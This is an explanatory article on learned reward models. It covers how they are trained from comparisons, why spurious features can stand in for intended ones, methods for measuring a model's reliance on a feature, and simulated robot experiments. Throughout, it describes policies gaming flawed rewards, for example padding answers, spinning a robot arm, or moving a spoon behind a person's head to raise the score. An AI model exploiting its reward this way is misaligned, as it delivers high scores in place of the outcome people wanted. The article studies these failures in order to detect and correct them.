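# Which features learned reward models rely on when conditions change

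## Reward models, features and why the training data leave the choice open

A reward model is a neural network that learns from comparisons to score behaviour. People, or an AI system standing in for them, look at two answers to the same question, or two recordings of a robot attempting the same task, and mark the one they prefer. From many such comparisons, the network learns to give a single answer or recording a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Developers use this method when they cannot write the goal as a formula. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the more helpful of two. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a reward model that learns what to achieve and a second system that learns how to achieve it.

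That second system is the policy, the part that acts or writes. The scores affect its output in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy is left unchanged. It writes N answers, and the one the reward model scores highest is used. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat such checks as a complement to reward models, because no program can check helpfulness, safety or tone in the same way.

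### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each option has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of

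loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the network scores the two options equally and falls towards zero as the preferred option's score rises above the other's. The gradient also shrinks, in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), so a pair that the network already ranks correctly by a gap of 3 has about a tenth of the effect on training of a pair it scores equally. Once a network has learned one way to rank its training pairs correctly, further training on them therefore does little to make it learn another.

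For text, developers usually start from a base model, a language model trained to predict the next word. They replace its final layer, which makes that prediction, with one that outputs a single number. The base model supplies a list of numbers describing the prompt and the response (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer takes their weighted sum. If the base model stays fixed, the procedure is logistic regression on the differences between two such lists, as Liu and colleagues point out. In practice, developers often train the base model's weights as well.

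The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given question changes no prediction or ranking. This ambiguity is harmless, but the ambiguity about what the score depends on matters.

### Many features, one label

A feature is any property of the input that a score could depend on, such as length, correctness, politeness or agreement with the user. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a user asks two systems who the president of South Africa is. One answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true as of its last update, and advises checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, but the label records only that choice, not the reason for it. The second answer is more up to date, and it is also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences.

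Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough to hold toys. Every comparison in the training data pairs a large red box with a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. Size is the intended feature, the property that the person meant to reward. Colour is a spurious feature, one that goes with the preferred option in the training data but does not matter to the person. A network that relies on colour alone makes no errors in training, but it leads the robot to the wrong box when the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one. Such a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it later receives is called a distribution shift.

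Let the score be a points for being large plus b points for being red. The numbers a and b are then the network's reliance on each feature, meaning how far the score depends on it. On every training pair, the preferred box scores a + b more than the other. A network with a = 3 and b = 0 gives the preferred box a 95% chance, as does a network with a = 0 and b = 3 or any other mixture that adds up to 3. All of these networks have exactly the same loss, so training fixes only the sum. On the swapped pair, the gap in favour of the large box is a − b, so the first network gives the large box a 95% chance and the second gives it 5%.

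### How many comparisons can tell two features apart

Real features seldom match as perfectly as size and colour do here. They are usually correlated, and the share of comparisons that break the pattern is a minority whose size can be calculated.

For each comparison, let d₁ be the amount by which the first option exceeds the second on one feature, and d₂ the same for another feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, work through the case in which d₁ and d₂ are normally distributed around zero with correlation ρ. When the two have the same sign, both features point to the same option, and the label cannot show which of them decided the matter. Only pairs with opposite signs can separate a network that uses the first feature from one that uses the second. Their share is

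1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The formula has a short geometric proof. We can write d₂ as ρ·d₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·e, where e is independent noise, and plot each comparison as the point (d₁, e). The cloud is round, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. One line through the centre divides positive from negative d₁, another does the same for d₂, and the two lines cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). The signs disagree only in the two opposite wedges with that angle, which together cover arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. This is another way of writing the formula.

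When the two features are uncorrelated, they conflict in half of all pairs. This share falls to about 14.4% at ρ = 0.9 and 4.5% at ρ = 0.99, and only these pairs can be used to distinguish the features. At ρ = 1 the features never conflict, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

The number of conflicting pairs overstates how much the data reveal about the weights, because the conflicting pairs that remain at high correlation also tend to be close calls, such as a box that is slightly larger and slightly less red. The information a comparison carries about the weights grows with the square of the difference in features, so close calls add little. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a bound on the error of a learned reward that reflects both the scarcity of conflicting pairs and their closeness. When the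 reward is a weighted sum of features, the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which measures how much the comparisons vary in the direction where they vary least. For two features on a common scale, that eigenvalue is 1 − ρ. The guarantee is therefore ten times weaker at ρ = 0.9 and a hundred times weaker at ρ = 0.99 than with uncorrelated features, while the number of conflicting pairs falls only about 3.5-fold and 11-fold.

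Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also measured the effect on language data. They took UltraFeedback, a public collection of model responses scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities, and defined the "true" reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated. They trained a small network on each set, using a fixed Llama-3-8B model to represent the text, and gave each network the responses and labels but not the quality scores. The second column below gives the count the formula predicts for normally distributed features, and the last two columns give the measured accuracy.

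| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs per 1,000 (formula) | Accuracy on new pairs like the training pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 500 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 403 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 295 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 144 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs were harder even for the network trained on uncorrelated qualities, so correlation explains only part of the gap between the last two columns. It does explain the fall from 64.5% to 57.8% down the last column, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on familiar pairs hardly changed over the same range, so the usual test would have shown almost no difference between the four networks. The high correlations are plausible, since the two qualities correlate at 0.63 across the whole of UltraFeedback. Both qualities were intended features in this experiment, so the problem was the balance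 between them. A spurious feature with the same correlation would pose the same statistical problem.

A second experiment in the same paper covers perfect correlation. It uses HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the type of prompt always matches the labeller's goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three designs of reward model on it, then tested them on combinations missing from the data, such as judging harmlessness on an ordinary request for help, with synthetic labels as the answer key. All three scored between 53% and 55%, against 64% to 68% on matched combinations. One design included a component meant to remove information about the prompt type, but it did no better than the others. It outperformed the plainest design only when some of the training data broke the pattern, scoring 58.9% against 55.9% when a tenth of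 the data did so and 63.7% against 60.0% when half did.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even with infinite data, so more data of the same kind may not settle the choice between them. Consistent with this, Pukdee and colleagues find that if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes people's choices, ideal training recovers those choices for the kinds of pair that the data compare, but is not guaranteed to do so for other pairs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the learned score as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

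### Why optimisation makes the choice matter

A reward model can rely on the wrong feature without making errors as long as that feature and the right one occur together. If every large box the robot encounters is red, a colour detector can find the large boxes. But training a policy on the reward model's scores changes the outputs being scored. Longer answers may have won in the training data because the short ones left out important qualifications, so length and quality rose together. The policy can add length without improving quality. As Zhao describes it, a correlation in the comparison data has then become a target, and the answers grow longer while becoming less useful.

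*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. An older example comes from Atari games, where the game's own score provides an independent check. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Leike and colleagues reproduce the training curves, which show the reward model's score rising while the game score collapses. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a milder version of this pattern in language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger reward model. Best-of-N sampling carries the same risk, since a larger N gives more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrates.

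These failures can occur even when the reward model tests well. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough test error guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions on which the policy can still be bad, because optimisation moves it to where the reward model had little data. Similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for straying from its starting point. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) links the failure to features by splitting the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. It constructs a two-outcome example in which the reward looks predictive in training but optimising it lowers the rate of acceptable outputs.

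It matters which feature a reward model has learned, but accuracy on familiar comparisons cannot show which one it is. To find out, experimenters have had to break the correlations on purpose, for instance with robot tasks in which a cue from training later becomes misleading. It is harder to predict, before conditions change, which of the features that fit a set of comparisons the reward model will rely on, and to identify what information would make that prediction possible. This problem is close to a riddle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked why people use "green" to predict future cases and not some contrived rival that fits the same evidence.

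## How reliance on a feature is measured

Saying that a reward model relies on length can mean that longer answers score higher on average, that lengthening an answer raises its score when nothing else changes, or that a policy trained on the scores will write longer answers. Each can be true without the others. If the long answers in a collection are mostly the correct ones, a model that scores only correctness will give long answers higher scores on average, but padding an answer won't raise its score. A policy trained on a model that rewards padding may still write short answers if other changes raise its score more. Methods for measuring reliance differ in which of these claims they can support.

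### Conflict tests

A conflict test uses pairs of options in which two features that agreed in training favor different options, and counts how often the reward model gives each option the higher score. The choice between a large blue box and a small red one is an example. Hwang and colleagues describe accuracy on comparisons outside the training distribution as a reliable yes-or-no test of whether a reward model has separated the cause of a preference from the features that accompany it.

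The detector is binary because its result depends only on which option scores higher. A network that gives 3 points for size and 2 for redness picks a large blue box over a small red one as reliably as a network that ignores colour, even though colour accounts for two-fifths of a large red box's score. The detector would show the first network's reliance on colour only if the small box were a deeper red that earned more than 3 points.

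Failures are harder to interpret, since the network may be relying on the spurious feature or may be unable to detect the intended one. A reward model that can't do arithmetic will misjudge sums whatever else it relies on. To address this problem in a test of agreement with users, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, keep only the questions on which the reward model scores the correct answer highest when the user offers no opinion, then add a wrong suggestion from the user. A fall in accuracy must also be compared with a baseline, because conflicting pairs can be harder for any network, as they were in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment.

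To measure reliance on length, Fein and colleagues produce three answers to each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions: a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They measure how often the reward model scores each correct version above the incorrect answer, using the unpadded version as the baseline. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance with the unpadded version but usually picked the padded one. Tested only on the padded pairs, it would have appeared to have some ability in arithmetic. Padding made several newer models more likely to choose the incorrect answer.

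### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one input that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature. If they differ in nothing else, any gap between their scores is an effect of that feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity to estimate as

effect = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where E is an average, R the score, X the prompt, Y(1) a response with the feature and Y(0) the same response without it. The naive alternative takes the average score of existing responses that have the feature and subtracts the average of those that lack it. That calculation mixes the feature's effect with the effects of everything that happens to accompany it.

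Researchers usually have a language model write the second version, and it tends to change more than instructed. Reber and colleagues demonstrate the problem with film reviews. Whether a review starts with a vowel should not affect its score, so they used that as the feature and added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o, told to make it start with a consonant, also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

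Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the corrected review so that it started with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. The difference between the two corrected versions is 0, as it should be. For a response y that has the feature, the two estimates are

single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

RATE: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

where Re(·, 0) is a rewrite that removes the feature and Re(·, 1) one that adds it. For a response without the feature, the same procedure runs in the opposite direction. As the experimenters added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to it.

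The side effects of rewriting cancel on average under two assumptions. The rewriter must make the same kinds of incidental change when it adds the feature as when it removes it, and those changes must add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. If a rewriter adds bullet points when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, the first assumption fails, and the effect of the bullet points is counted as an effect of length. There is no independent standard for the quality of a rewrite, so researchers have to read samples and judge them.

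On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. Fein and colleagues held correctness fixed and still found length effects in all five of their models. However, they used a single-rewrite design, comparing an original answer with a padded rewrite, so side effects of the rewriting may explain part of the length effect they measured.

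Another safeguard is to test both responses in a pair. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a suspected feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The feature passes only if the first score rises and the second falls. When GPT-4o read pairs of responses and proposed features to explain the scores, only 35% to 38% of its proposals passed, depending on the reward model. A plausible explanation for a score difference is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested it by changing the responses and scoring them again.

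The method in *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites surface properties of the preferred response, such as formatting and tone, and records both how much its lead in score over the rejected response changes and whether that lead disappears. A fall from 4 to 1 is large but doesn't affect the ranking, while a smaller fall from 0.2 to −0.1 reverses it. When no valid rewrite is available, the method sets the sensitivity to zero, so a zero can mean either that the score was stable or that no test was run.

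A measured effect is not necessarily a fault, because people may share the preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's procedure to make pairs for five features, including list formatting and vagueness, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. It reports skew, the share of pairs in which a model favours the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. Models favoured the version with more list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but reward models disagreed with people in only about 15%, since people often preferred lists too. For vagueness, reward models and people disagreed in more than half of the pairs.

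### Regression on labelled features

Regression can estimate many features at once without any rewriting. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label 19 features in the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF, the collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then fitted

score = α + Σ β_f · (1 if the response has feature f, otherwise 0) + error,

with a separate α for each pair to absorb whatever its two responses share, such as the topic. They call β_f the feature imprint. They compared a reward model trained on other data with a version whose training also included HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. In the later model, a harmless response thus scored about 2.1 points more than a harmful one with the same other labels, on scores that ranged from −8.5 to 6.2.

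These figures depend on the quality of the labels. Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models relabel 1% of the data. The new harmlessness labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of those for sentiment and eloquence had no correlation with its labels. The eloquence imprint therefore describes how the score relates to GPT-4 Turbo's eloquence labels. Because of the separate α, a pair provides direct evidence about harmlessness only when its two responses have different harmlessness labels. In 73% of pairs, the two responses had identical labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so at most 27% of pairs provide direct evidence for the harmlessness imprint.

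The researchers dropped strongly correlated features, meaning any feature for which the others could explain more than 80% of the variance. This is standard practice because the fit cannot separate such features reliably, but it also removes the features most likely to stand in for one another in a reward model.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a general definition for regressions of this kind. Let Φ be the vector of measured features and r the score. The linear reliance of the score on the features is

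g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φr],

with averages over a stated set of inputs. E[Φr] records how each feature varies with the score, and E[ΦΦᵀ] records how the features vary with each other. Multiplying by the inverse of the second corrects for the overlap, so that length gets no credit for points that another listed feature explains. The result is the set of weights that makes a weighted sum of the features match the score as closely as possible, by average squared error. If two features always match, as size and colour do in the box example, the matrix has no inverse and g is undefined.

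The vector g is a property of a reward model, a list of features and a set of inputs taken together. Consider a score that depends only on length: it rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words and then stays at 3. With a constant term in the list of features, the formula gives these coefficients:

| Lengths of the answers, in words | Scores | Length coefficient, in points per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
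| 100, 200, 300 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| 400, 500, 600 | 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| All six | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.37 |

The scoring rule is the same in every row. An auditor who had only the long answers would report no reliance on length, even though a policy that starts with 100-word answers would gain points for every added word up to 300. The fit also needs a constant term. Without one, the line has to pass through zero, and the long answers alone would give a coefficient of 0.58 just because their scores are positive.

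The result can also depend on how the inputs are grouped. Lamparth and colleagues retested a correction by Huang and colleagues that removes the overall relation between score and length. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the models had a negative correlation after the correction, and in three of them it was stronger than before. The correlation within prompts is the relevant one for best-of-N sampling, which chooses between answers to the same prompt.

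Feature imprints and g both describe correlations. If correctness raises the score but is missing from the list of features, a regression can attribute its effect to a correlated feature such as length.

### Gradient saliency

When the inputs are numbers, such as pixel values or joint angles, a researcher can compute the gradient ∂R/∂x, the rate at which the score R changes with the input x. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this for networks that score moves in simple games. They trained the networks on the true reward values rather than on comparisons, so noisy human labels cannot explain the networks' errors.

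In one game, the agent earns a point when it reaches a goal square in one of two corners. The network receives pictures from before and after each move. The game's rule uses both, because the agent hides the goal when it arrives and only the earlier picture shows where the goal was. The gradients were large for the later picture and small for the earlier one. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a point whenever no goal was visible in the later picture, and they tested this on pictures that the game never produces. When they deleted the goal, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they put goals in both corners and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0.

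The gradients suggested a hypothesis, which the constructed pictures then tested. A gradient describes only small changes around one input. In the length example, the gradient is 0.01 points per word at 200 words and zero at 400, even though cutting a 400-word answer to 200 words would lower its score by a full point.

A gradient also does not show how far a feature can move. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.1 that can move by 100 units can change the reward by 10 points, more than a feature with a weight of 3 that can move by only one unit. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) therefore considers gradients alongside the range of each feature. In a simulated task where a robot arm should reach a target, the reward model had only a slight positive gradient for joint speed. But speed could vary a great deal, and the trained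 policy earned its reward by spinning the arm.

### Probes and projection

In a language model, researchers can also look for a feature in the activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes from a text. Fein and colleagues collect final-layer activations h⁺ for examples with a feature and h⁻ for examples without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻), scaled to length 1.

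For hedging, the two groups contain the same answers, but those in the first group begin with an admission of uncertainty. The researchers then subtract the part of each activation that lies along p:

h_new = h − α(p·h)p.

At α = 1, nothing remains along p. At α = 0.5, half remains, and at α = 1.5 the component changes sign.

The last layer of the reward model computes the score as a weighted sum w·h, so the projection changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p). The factor w·p distinguishes a feature that the network uses from one that it only represents. Even if a probe detects hedging almost perfectly, removing its direction p leaves every score unchanged when w·p is zero.

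Projection is an intervention, so it provides evidence that a direction inside the network affects the score, but that direction may carry more than the named feature. For example, a direction computed from padded and short answers includes every average difference between the two groups. When Fein and colleagues applied projection to agreement with users, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

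The right projection strength, α, also differs between models. In another test, the researchers added low, medium or high confidence labels to answers and measured the correlation between the label the reward model scored highest and whether the answer was correct. After they projected out the directions for stated confidence at α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model with 8 billion parameters. In another model of the same size, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, which suggests the removed directions also carried useful information. At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero in both models.

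*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies a similar idea to single neurons. It selects neurons whose activity correlates with a spurious feature, then distinguishes the total effect from the controlled direct effect. The total effect is the ordinary gap between two responses' scores. The controlled direct effect is the gap after the experimenter fixes the selected neurons at the same values for both responses, which removes any difference that passes through those neurons. Fixing them at their median activity gave better results on reward-model benchmarks than fixing them at zero.

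### EPIC: the distance between two reward functions

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) measures the distance between two whole reward functions, not reliance on a particular feature. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* because a policy can perform well even if the reward it was trained on is wrong. For example, a user might prefer outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. Policies trained on either reward go to A, so the error shows only when A becomes unreachable.

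EPIC applies to tasks in which an action a takes the system from a state s to a state s′. A reward for such a task can include a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a value to each state and γ discounts later rewards. Over a whole run, these bonuses cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they do not change which policy is best. EPIC first removes them by computing

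C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently at random. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and such bonuses, and 1 when the adjusted rewards are perfectly opposed. For a language reward model that scores whole answers, the only such bonus is a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model also leaves this constant undetermined, which is harmless.

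Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much true reward a policy can lose by optimising the learned reward, if the chosen transitions cover those the policy will encounter. A large distance doesn't always lead to a loss. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good. The guarantee also depends on the overall size of the reward function. A "sound" metric would limit the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of this type does so.

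Because EPIC draws states independently, it can require a learned reward model to score impossible transitions, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out that the model's output for these transitions is likely to be arbitrary, since nothing similar appeared in training. Their alternative draws the next states from a model of the environment, and it predicted policy performance better than EPIC in two simulated tasks.

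The choice of transitions can reverse which of two reward models has the smaller EPIC distance to the true reward. Tien and colleagues trained one reward model on error-free preferences and another on noisy ones, for a task in which a robot feeds a person. On data like that used to train the reward models, the model trained on noisy preferences was closer to the true reward, at 0.136 against 0.165. On data from policy training, it was further away, at 0.164 against 0.130. EPIC also requires a reference reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks, and the distance does not identify which feature is responsible for a difference.

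### What an optimised policy will exploit

A feature can change the score a great deal without affecting the policy. Michaud and colleagues applied their goal-square network to a version of the game with goals in both corners. Its outputs were badly wrong, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. Yet policies trained on these outputs did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The same network would fail in a game with an object that deletes the goals, since it would give the agent a point for going to that object. With the spinning robot arm, by contrast, a slight effect on the score dominated the policy's behaviour.

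Which features a policy exploits therefore depends on which ones it can change, how far it can change them, and how the reward model scores the resulting outputs. For this reason, Reber and colleagues say their estimates do not show how a language model trained on the reward will behave. Correcting the reward model for one feature can also lead the policy to exploit another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, a language model's answers became shorter, but the model stated more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed audit set can rule out such a shift. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward model, using best-of-N sampling or a short training run, with at least two starting policies from different model families. They also recommend recording changes in length, stated confidence,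 flattery and correctness.

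## Cues that hold only in the training data: robot tasks and image questions

The robot arm that spun instead of reaching its target comes from the first systematic study of how reward models trained on comparisons pick up the wrong feature. The final version, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

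Each simulator has a built-in reward, so the researchers knew the true reward, which real projects don't. They trained an expert policy on this reward and recorded runs in which random actions replaced the expert's between 0% and 100% of the time. They used the built-in reward to label the better run in each pair, so the labels contained no human error. Comparing every pair among 40, 120 and 324 runs gave training sets of 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, and another 60 runs gave 1,770 test comparisons. The researchers also ensured that the reward models' input contained everything the true reward depends on. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward. The results with the largest training set were as follows.

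| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Task success, policy trained on the learned reward | Task success, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models scored the bad policies above the good ones, so poor policy training cannot explain these failures. In the Feeding task, the learned reward gave an average of 277 to the policy trained on it and 124 to the policy trained on the true reward. The true reward gave the same two policies −27 and 129, respectively.

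Adding comparisons helped some tasks more than others. Success in Feeding rose from 6% to 44%, then 60%, as the training set grew. In Reacher it rose only from 4% to 10%, and the policy's average true reward fell from −13 to −43 even as the reward model's test accuracy went up. A fourth task, HalfCheetah, was a partial exception. It rewards a simulated runner almost entirely for forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the policy trained on its own output higher than the better policy, but with 52,326 it scored the better policy clearly higher. The policy trained on the learned reward still did badly, and Tien and colleagues attribute this to the policy training.

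### Why the robot moved the spoon behind the head

In Feeding, the network used a relevant measurement in the wrong way. One of its inputs, d, gives the spoon's position relative to the mouth along a line from front to back. It is negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. Leaving aside the other parts of the task, the true reward and the learned reward behave like

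true reward = −|d|

learned reward = d.

The true and learned rewards are equal when d is negative or zero. A spoon 30 cm in front of the mouth gets −30 from both, and a spoon at the mouth gets 0. When the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 but the learned reward is +20.

Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, where the formulas agree, so the comparisons did little to train the network to use the absolute value. The test comparisons came from the same kinds of run, so they could not reveal the problem. When a policy trained on the learned reward brought the spoon to the mouth, the score still increased in the direction of travel, so the policy learned to keep moving towards the back of the head. The gradients confirm this, since a correct reward's gradient would change sign at the mouth, but the learned reward's stayed positive.

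Both formulas use the same input, so deleting irrelevant inputs cannot remove the error. The Itch Scratching model made a similar mistake along a different axis and also rewarded particular movements of two arm joints.

### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and missing information

In Reacher, the policy's performance did improve, almost linearly, as Tien and colleagues removed joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates from the network's inputs. They call these inputs distractors. The true reward depends only on the distance from the tip to the target and on the effort of the motors. The small weight on speed that led to the spinning came from only a slight excess of fast-moving states with high reward in the training data. Test accuracy also rose a little without the distractors, so the comparisons had contained some evidence against them. This remedy requires a developer to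 know which inputs are irrelevant.

The researchers next simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. One chose between runs with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model, one gave less weight to the early part of a run, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one gave the wrong answer a tenth of the time. The policies became much worse while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. The probabilistic labeller got fewer than 3% of the training pairs wrong, and the reward model trained on its labels did at least as well on the test as one trained on perfect labels. The same was true of the labeller that skipped poor pairs. Skipping introduces no false labels, but it removes information about how to rank bad behaviour, which a policy may need early in training. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

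Missing information lowered performance even more. In one Feeding experiment, the reward model's input included the spoon but not what happened to the food. The resulting policy moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had full information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though its own input left out the food, so a reward model may need information that the policy doesn't. Results with full information vary a good deal, since the success rate in the main Feeding experiment was only 60%, but both rates are far above 4%.

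The reward model failed on the Itch Scratching task even with perfect labels, full information, more data, larger networks and no distractors. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network had all the measurements it needed to compute this, including those from the previous moment. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that cues involving a few variables, which hold throughout a run, keep the network from learning a rule that combines many variables. If they are right, how easily a network can compute a feature helps predict whether the network will use it, but this experiment did not vary the rule's difficulty in a controlled way.

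Larger networks gave steadily better policies only in Feeding with the largest training set. In one comparison, the larger network was closer to the true reward on data like the training data (EPIC distance 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on data from policy training (0.707 against 0.598). Penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution made the results worse. The penalty came from another learned network, which the policy also exploited.

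### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues turned their example of the red and blue boxes into an experiment in which a simulated robot must pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the other two. The test swapped the colours. Some reward models received each cube's colour, size and position as numbers, and others received camera images. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on a single task with ordinary comparisons.

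| Task | Numbers, training colours | Numbers, swapped colours | Images, training colours | Images, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

Size and colour matched perfectly within every task, so the calculation with two features would allow any mixture of them. The networks settled on quite different mixtures. They relied mostly on size in three of the tasks when given numbers. When given images, they relied almost completely on colour in the pulling task and mostly on colour in the picking task. The two picking figures for images add up to 100%, as one would expect from a network that ignores size, because swapping the colours reverses each of its choices, turning successes into failures and vice versa.

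The form of the input therefore seems to affect which feature a model relies on, perhaps because a network can read colour from pixels more easily than size. Other differences may also have contributed, because the image models had 500 comparisons per task instead of 1,000 and saw longer clips produced by a different kind of robot controller. The form of the input does not explain why the models given numbers scored 99% on pushing and 54% on picking.

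As a remedy, Hwang and colleagues add a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward model turns the recording of the robot into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²)ψ.

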